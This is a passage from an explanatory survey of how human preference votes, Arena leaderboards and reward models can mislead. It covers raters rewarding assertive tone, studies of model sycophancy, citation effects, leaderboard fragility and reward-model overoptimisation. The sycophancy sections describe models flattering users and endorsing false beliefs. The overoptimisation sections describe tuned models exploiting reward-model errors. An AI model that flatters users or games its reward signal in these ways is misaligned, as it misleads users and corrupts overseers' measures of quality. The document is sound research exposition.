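Majority voting does not remove a bias that most raters share. The bias even makes the votes look more reliable, because raters who share it agree with each other.

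Tone is one source of such bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

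In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real mistakes, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check had found fewer.

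Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the quality ratings, since good responses may sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence because the researchers controlled the tone. But they cover only ratings of models from 2023, and the researchers who estimated the true error rates knew what they were testing.

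### Responses that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a model to predict from these features which response the human preferred. It predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be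 preferred.

The same researchers then tested raters on 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers who could not look anything up chose between a response that argued convincingly for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Raters who chose the false response probably could not tell which argument was sound. Hurt pride does not explain their choice, because they were not the users being corrected.

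Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but a count of agreeable responses includes those cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. It used a judge model to assess whether each user claim was valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 responses, the judge model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The study applied the judge model to HH-RLHF, a dataset from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users send a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four responses.

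| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more with the user | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Overall, raters favoured agreement with the user only slightly, and often where it was justified. When the user had made a correct factual claim, raters favoured agreement by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, raters in Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in HH-RLHF favoured it by 3.4 and those in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3.

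Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of this contrast to how each dataset collects its votes. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request. People plausibly like being told they are right more than they like seeing others told so. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who votes.

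People can give higher ratings to responses that may well serve them worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, that compared similar users given different responses. In one, people read a response to an invented quarrel in which online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their conduct or did not. In both experiments, participants who received endorsing responses rated them 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again than the other participants did. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

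Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions, another put accuracy above agreement, and two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right in the end 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Two hundred participants then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version on either measure.

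Extra flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated responses to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They rated the neutral or affirmative responses higher than both the critical and the sycophantic ones.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. The endorsing model in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues supported users about as often as commercial models did at the time, so it probably corresponds to the ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's later study, not to the sycophantic versions. In both studies, users preferred a normally agreeable assistant to one that challenged them. It is not established whether they would like an even more agreeable assistant better, or why they had this preference. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions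 changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they cannot say whether anyone would knowingly choose the less accurate assistant.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations ought to make a response easier to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied whether votes depend on what the cited pages contain. Search Arena is a section of Chatbot Arena in which the models can search the web, and in seven weeks of spring 2025 it collected 12,652 votes. The researchers added features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry model:

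$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two language models' scores, and $z_k$ is the normalised difference between their responses in feature $k$, such as length or number of citations. The coefficient $\beta_k$ measures how strongly votes go with that feature. It was 0.334 for length overall, but only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a simple fact. For the number of citations, it was 0.209.

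The researchers had a language model split responses into single claims, pair each claim with the page it cited, and classify the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Because this was expensive, they did it for only about 100 English conversations per type of request. For two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) corresponds to a 57.1% chance of winning the vote, and the same lead in irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) corresponds to a 56.8% chance. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not statistically significant.

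Users seem to reward the presence of citations without often opening them. But the citations were not randomly assigned, so a response with many loosely related sources may also have been better in other ways. The label "irrelevant" also covers claims that subtly go beyond what the source supports. Voters did care somewhat about the sources, since responses that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When the researchers read some of the losing responses, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

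### Arena's factuality audit

In July 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) began to check facts separately from votes. It takes a random sample of battles, which are users' comparisons of two models, and extracts the individual claims from both responses, keeping only those that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. A statement of the US president's age qualifies, but the opinion that he is doing a good job does not. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified answers.

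The response with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and the size of the gap determines how clearly it wins:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{t}_A - \bar{t}_B}{\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $\bar{t}_A$ and $\bar{t}_B$ are the two averages, and $q$ is the result for response A, from 0 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win. Arena sets the constant $\tau$ so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false. A model that never makes checkable claims cannot lose on factuality, so Arena relies on human votes to penalise it.

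By the time of the announcement, the agents had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary chat, models made about five checkable claims per response, and 87% of all claims were true. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. It now offers an optional ranking that combines the two, with a default weight of 25% for factuality. As that weight increases, most of the models that voters like best fall in the ranking.

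AI agents produce the audit's verdicts, so these are not gold labels in the sense of answers that people have verified one by one. If the agents rely on the same unreliable web pages as the models they check, they will miss the resulting errors. Arena argues that models are increasingly better at checking facts than people are, and no human panel could verify 2 million claims. Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

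Voters may still take truth into account despite the weak correlation. The correlation compares whole models, and much of what separates them in votes has nothing to do with checkable facts. When raters can check a response, their choices may follow correctness fairly closely. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw pairs of responses with relevant background material. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched an automated correctness score 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%.

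Critics of Arena have long complained that its voters reward style. Arena replies that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because good prose and clear formatting are part of communicating well. It sees the real danger as style hiding errors, and proposes looking for the errors directly instead of penalising style. This is a reasonable answer when a response contains false statements of fact. It does not cover a response that wrongly tells a user he was right in a quarrel with his sister, because that response may contain no claim a search agent could check.

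## What win rates and rankings show

A leaderboard reduces thousands or millions of votes to one score per model. Readers can then compare models that no user saw side by side, but the score omits who voted, on which prompts, and how strongly they felt.

### From votes to a score

The simplest summary of a model's votes is its average win rate, but this depends on its opponents. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons with weak models may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula also used to train reward models, to all the votes at once. The fit finds the set of language model scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. With these scores, each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total.

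Arena reports these scores on a scale familiar from chess ratings. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of two models,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

With a lead of 70 points, the exponent is −0.175, the power of ten is about 0.67, and the probability is 1/1.67, or 60%.

| Lead in points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 200 | 76% |
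| 400 | 91% |

So a 70-point lead may look decisive on a leaderboard, but the lower-scoring model still wins four comparisons in ten.

Ties complicate these percentages because Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A model with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses therefore also has a 60% win rate. The same votes can also give different results depending on the ranking method, according to the University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them*, which describes researchers' comparison of four methods.

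As with reward scores, only the differences between models' scores matter, so someone has to set the overall level by convention. In the votes that Huang and colleagues studied, Arena had fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1,114. A sample calculation in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* (LMArena was Arena's name in 2025) does not use that anchor, and it gives Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124. No score on either scale means that a model is good, because if every model became worse but voters' choices between them stayed the same, no score would change.

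A score also depends on the mix of prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena, found that the share of Russian prompts on the site rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. To see how such a shift can reorder models, take two models from one of their simulations. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% of the time on another. If the first type makes up a share $s$ of the prompts, and there are no ties, B's overall win rate is

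$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.7s$$

B ranks above D if $s$ is more than 43% and below D if it is less, even though neither model has changed. In the simulation, the task mix shifted halfway through. When D left the board before the shift, the four simulated models finished in a different order than when D stayed, because D's record came only from the old mix.

### Groups of voters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores can describe all the votes. The assumption fails if groups of voters want different things. Suppose three groups of equal size rank models A, B and C as follows.

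| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | B | B | C |
| C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A wins 2 to 1 | B wins 2 to 1 | C wins 2 to 1 |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C at the same rate, each needs a lead of 120 points over the model it beats. That would put A 240 points above C, with an expected win rate of 80%, but A beats C only a third of the time.

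If the site compares each pair equally often, every model wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the predictions.

If the site compares A with B three times as often as it compares the other pairs, the fit puts A first, C second and B last, with 67 points between A and B, even though two-thirds of voters prefer C to A. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has given less weight to the most common kinds of comparison since July 2025. In this example, weighting the three pairs equally would restore the three-way tie, but the scores still wouldn't show which model voters prefer in each pair.

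This is a constructed case, and real votes may rarely form such a clean cycle. An evaluator can look for a cycle by comparing each pair's predicted win rate with its observed win rate. Ranking the models separately for each group of voters would also reveal it. Arena publishes rankings by type of prompt, including one for the 5.5% of prompts that it classifies as expert-level, but people who send the same type of prompt may still disagree.

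A second loss occurs because every vote counts the same. Suppose 100 people ask for a letter to their landlord. Model A writes in lively, idiomatic English, and model B writes plainly. Sixty people slightly prefer A's letter and would give it 8 out of 10, against 7 for B's. The other 40 are still learning English and cannot tell what A's letter commits them to, so they would give it 2, against 7 for B's. A wins 60% of the votes, giving it a 70-point lead, but its average grade is 5.6 and B's is 7.

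Grades are hard to compare between people, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and weighting their votes accordingly. That would reduce the influence of people who were guessing, but it would not solve the landlord problem, because someone can be quite certain of a slight preference.

### Adjusting for style

Arena also uses a method called style control to try to separate a response's style from the rest of its appeal. Like the Search Arena paper, it adds measured features of the responses, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry formula. The adjusted score estimates which model voters would prefer if their responses were equal in those features.

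The adjustment for length can be large. The length coefficient from the Search Arena votes corresponds to 58 points on the 400-point scale, so a model whose responses were one normalised unit longer than its rival's would lose 58 points of its lead.

It is less clear whether the model should lose those points. The adjustment removes an unearned advantage if the longer responses are padded, but it removes deserved credit if they are longer because they cover more of the question, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which is true. Style control also doesn't adjust for features nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

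The same technique works better for influences that clearly have nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes from a new format that turns an ordinary chat into a comparison. Voters favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

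### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking exactly.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and in each of the removed votes, one of them had lost to a much lower-ranked model. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss leaves a gap of 0.95, while a loss to an equal opponent leaves a gap of 0.5.

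One of the votes came from a student who wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of responses to GPT-5.1, it picked the losing response each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. But the student may have preferred the weaker model's list, which included chatbots and image recognition. Removing the votes tests the ranking but doesn't show that the votes were wrong.

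MT-Bench's ranking was much more stable than Chatbot Arena's. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, compared with 0.003% for Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench uses 80 prepared questions, and most of its raters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the careful questions and skilled raters probably explain the difference. However, MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two could have the same effect.

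Other results in the study suggest that the gap between the leader and its closest rivals matters a great deal. When the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena comparison that involved the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to unseat the leader. After they also deleted the third-, fourth- and fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63. Rankings can also be this sensitive without voters, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team.

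If model A beats model B by 510 votes to 490, removing 20 of A's wins produces a tie. If A wins by 600 to 400, it takes 200. The study is therefore good evidence that neighbouring ranks at the top can be practically tied, but not that a few votes could reverse a 200-point lead. Still, 63 votes were only 0.1% of the data, so a visible gap doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. They also tested a worst case, in which someone picks the votes to remove. On a version of the ranking that used confidence intervals to identify ties, removing 29 chosen votes was enough to change which models shared first place. A confidence interval describes chance variation, but it doesn't show whether a result depends on a few unusual votes.

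In November 2025, Arena began publishing a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. In the sample calculation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used votes released in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came third with a score of 1,093 and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Its rank among the ten models listed could be anywhere from second to eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first because its interval started at 1,118, above the top of every other model's interval.

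### The dispute over private testing and data

All of this assumes that Arena treats models alike, which Singh and colleagues disputed. They examined about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this interest in the paper.

They objected mainly to private testing, in which Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish a score only for the version they released. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4. The best score among many variants is likely to be too high, because the winning variant probably had some luck.

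To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how widely the simulation assumed the variants differed. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

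A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical variants. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a win rate is 0.91 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The highest of 50 independent errors is on average 2.25 standard errors above zero, or about 14 points. The advantage grows with fewer votes. The two Cohere copies had intervals of roughly ±21 points, and the best of 27 identical models with such intervals would score about 21 points too high.

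Real variants are not identical, and the two sides disagree most about what follows from their differences. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best variant, and that the luck disappears as new votes come in. But a variant that wins because it suits Arena's voters keeps that advantage however many of them vote. Whether it is also the best variant for other people depends on how closely their tastes and prompts match those of Arena's voters. A developer with 27 attempts can also tailor its release to these voters more closely than a developer with one.

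Arena denied giving anyone preferential access. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they monitored, and inferred that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

The second charge was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Arena replied that the paper had undercounted open models, which accounted for 40.9% of comparisons. Much of the difference arises because the paper lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including them raises its total for open models to 38.6%.

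To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that a language model had judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, so they did not show a gain among human voters. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train for this kind of prompt without improving the model more generally.

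Arena has since changed several of its practices. It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, after Singh and colleagues reported that 205 models had effectively disappeared from comparisons while only 47 were officially listed as retired. In September 2025 it began filtering out voters with anomalous patterns and marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until the models receive enough new votes after release. Arena has not adopted the study's central recommendation, to publish every score. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

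Arena has a commercial interest in its relations with developers. It began selling evaluation services to companies and AI laboratories in September 2025, and in *$100M in eight months* it reports annualised revenue of more than $100 million. The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, all of which have models on its leaderboard. This does not show that payment affects any score. Outsiders can check the method in Arena's published ranking code, but they cannot fully reproduce the current ranking because Arena releases only a fraction of the votes.

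### The claim a ranking supports

A ranking can support a claim about which model a particular population prefers on particular prompts, but the full claim includes more than a rank. In the July 2025 sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, in tenth place, by 63 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 54 to 72 points. This lead means that people who used the site in that period, voting on prompts they had written, would choose Gemini 2.5 Pro's response over Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 59% of the time, with an interval from 58% to 60% and ties counted as half a win.

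## Why an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good tuned model

Before using hundreds of GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, a developer would like to know whether a reward model will produce a good tuned model. Developers usually check this by measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out votes. That is a sound test of the reward model as a classifier, provided the evaluator accounts for how much disagreement between raters limits the achievable accuracy, but it is a much weaker guide to how good the tuned model will be.

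### Accuracy before and after tuning

Held-out accuracy estimates performance on new cases from the same source. For a reward model, that source is a collection of responses produced before tuning. Tuning changes the responses by making high-scoring ones more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt, adapted here with invented reward scores. The starting model writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so it badly overrates C. If an evaluator draws pairs of different responses from the starting model, 92% of the pairs compare A with B, and the reward model ranks these correctly. It misranks the other 8%, which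 all include C.

As the developer lowers $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the exact solution of the tuning objective puts more probability on the responses that the reward model scores highest.

| | Share of C | Average reward score | Average true quality | Reward model's accuracy on pairs from this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 92% |
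| $\beta = 0.3$ | 7% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 75% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 42% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 13% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 94% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.1% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Light tuning improves true quality, mainly by moving probability from B to A. Stronger tuning moves probability to C, and true quality falls below its starting level while the reward score keeps rising.

Real reward models can also do worse on the responses that matter for tuning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It correctly ranked 76.2% of the pairs in that dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the language model it was supposed to tune. Part of the drop arises because two responses from one model are harder to tell apart, and even a reward model trained only on such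 pairs reached just 66.0%. The remaining gap of about seven points probably arises because the first reward model wasn't trained on responses like these, and the researchers measured it before tuning had changed the language model.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Tracking the decline in quality through training would require a great many human votes at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

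The language model's responses were optimised against the proxy reward model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the language model's parameters, but a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the proxy picks a response because of an error in its scoring.

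In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised responses had moved from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence used in the tuning objective. For best-of-$n$ this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The fitted gold scores were

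$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight), and both scores are measured relative to the starting model's.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{bon}}}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

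At twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$, the gain has fallen to zero. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so distances are not comparable between the two methods.

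Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

They discuss four ways in which a proxy can mislead, and use two of them, noise and unfamiliar responses, to explain the shape of the curves. To see the effect of noise, suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

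$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If signal and noise vary equally, a response that the proxy scores at 2 is worth 1 on average. More optimisation would still help, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

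Larger proxy reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. Developers could therefore use held-out performance to predict the outcome to some extent, but not to decide when to stop tuning.

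The experiment's main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, trained to predict votes. A falling gold score shows that the proxy's scores had diverged from the gold model's, but the experiment could not detect responses that both models overrated. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

### Later work on overoptimisation

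Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

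Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that a proxy reached before any decline closely followed

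$$R_{\max}(M) = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has arrived by about 10,300, and the other 290,000 or so comparisons buy the rest. The accompanying theory implies that the divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with $\log M$, so doubling the data adds about 0.7. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, which leaves the exact shape uncertain, but the diminishing returns are plain. Aouad and colleagues left human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

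Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, starting with small models already tuned for 600 steps against a proxy reward model built from 3,000 pairs. A typical response from these starting models contained about 16 headers and bold phrases, plus 15 list markers. On a common scale, the proxy scored these responses about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the gold standard, the average of two stronger reward models.

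A developer who notices such habits will usually edit the reward model and train again. Wang and colleagues forecast the effect of an edit from the current model's responses:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of a response, such as its number of headers, $\Delta r$ is the change in the response's score when the reward model is edited, and $\Delta s$ is the predicted change in how much of that feature the language model produces. The covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant. If the responses with the most headers lose the most points, the forecast is fewer headers. After 200 training steps, all 20 changes with a consistent forecast had gone in the predicted direction, but the researchers had excluded two of their eight edited reward models because response length got out of control.

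Quality was harder to forecast. Over the first 30 steps, the same method ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order of the experimental edits had reversed, but the order of three real upgrades to the reward model had not. So although a test on the current model's own responses should be better than a test on old votes, it can go out of date within a single training run.

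### Predicting the tuned model from a benchmark

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and scores a reward model by how often the model ranks the chosen response higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores predict the quality of the tuned model by tuning language models with different reward models and having people vote on their responses.

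They also built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. The other has 2,555 prompts from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each prompt. A program can check whether each response is correct, so this part has the ground truth that Gao and colleagues lacked. When reward models picked the best of up to 32 answers to the coding problems, many of them made worse picks as the number of answers grew. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs when the gold standard is ground truth instead of another model.

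For the voting experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular, high-performing reward models. Each one scored 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to tune a copy of Llama on the resulting preferences. They put the nine tuned copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with some untuned models, and collected 12,190 votes.

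| Reward model used for tuning | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 | 1,206–1,226 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 | 1,194–1,212 |
| None (untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1,178 | 1,168–1,187 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 | 1,163–1,180 |

Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untuned model, though the intervals overlap. The smaller InternLM2 reward model produced a better result than the larger one. But the spread was modest. The best copy led the worst by 44 points, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons.

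Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores. RewardBench may still be useful, because Frick and colleagues had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a benchmark that separates good reward models from bad ones may fail to order the best. Developers may also have adapted their reward models to RewardBench.

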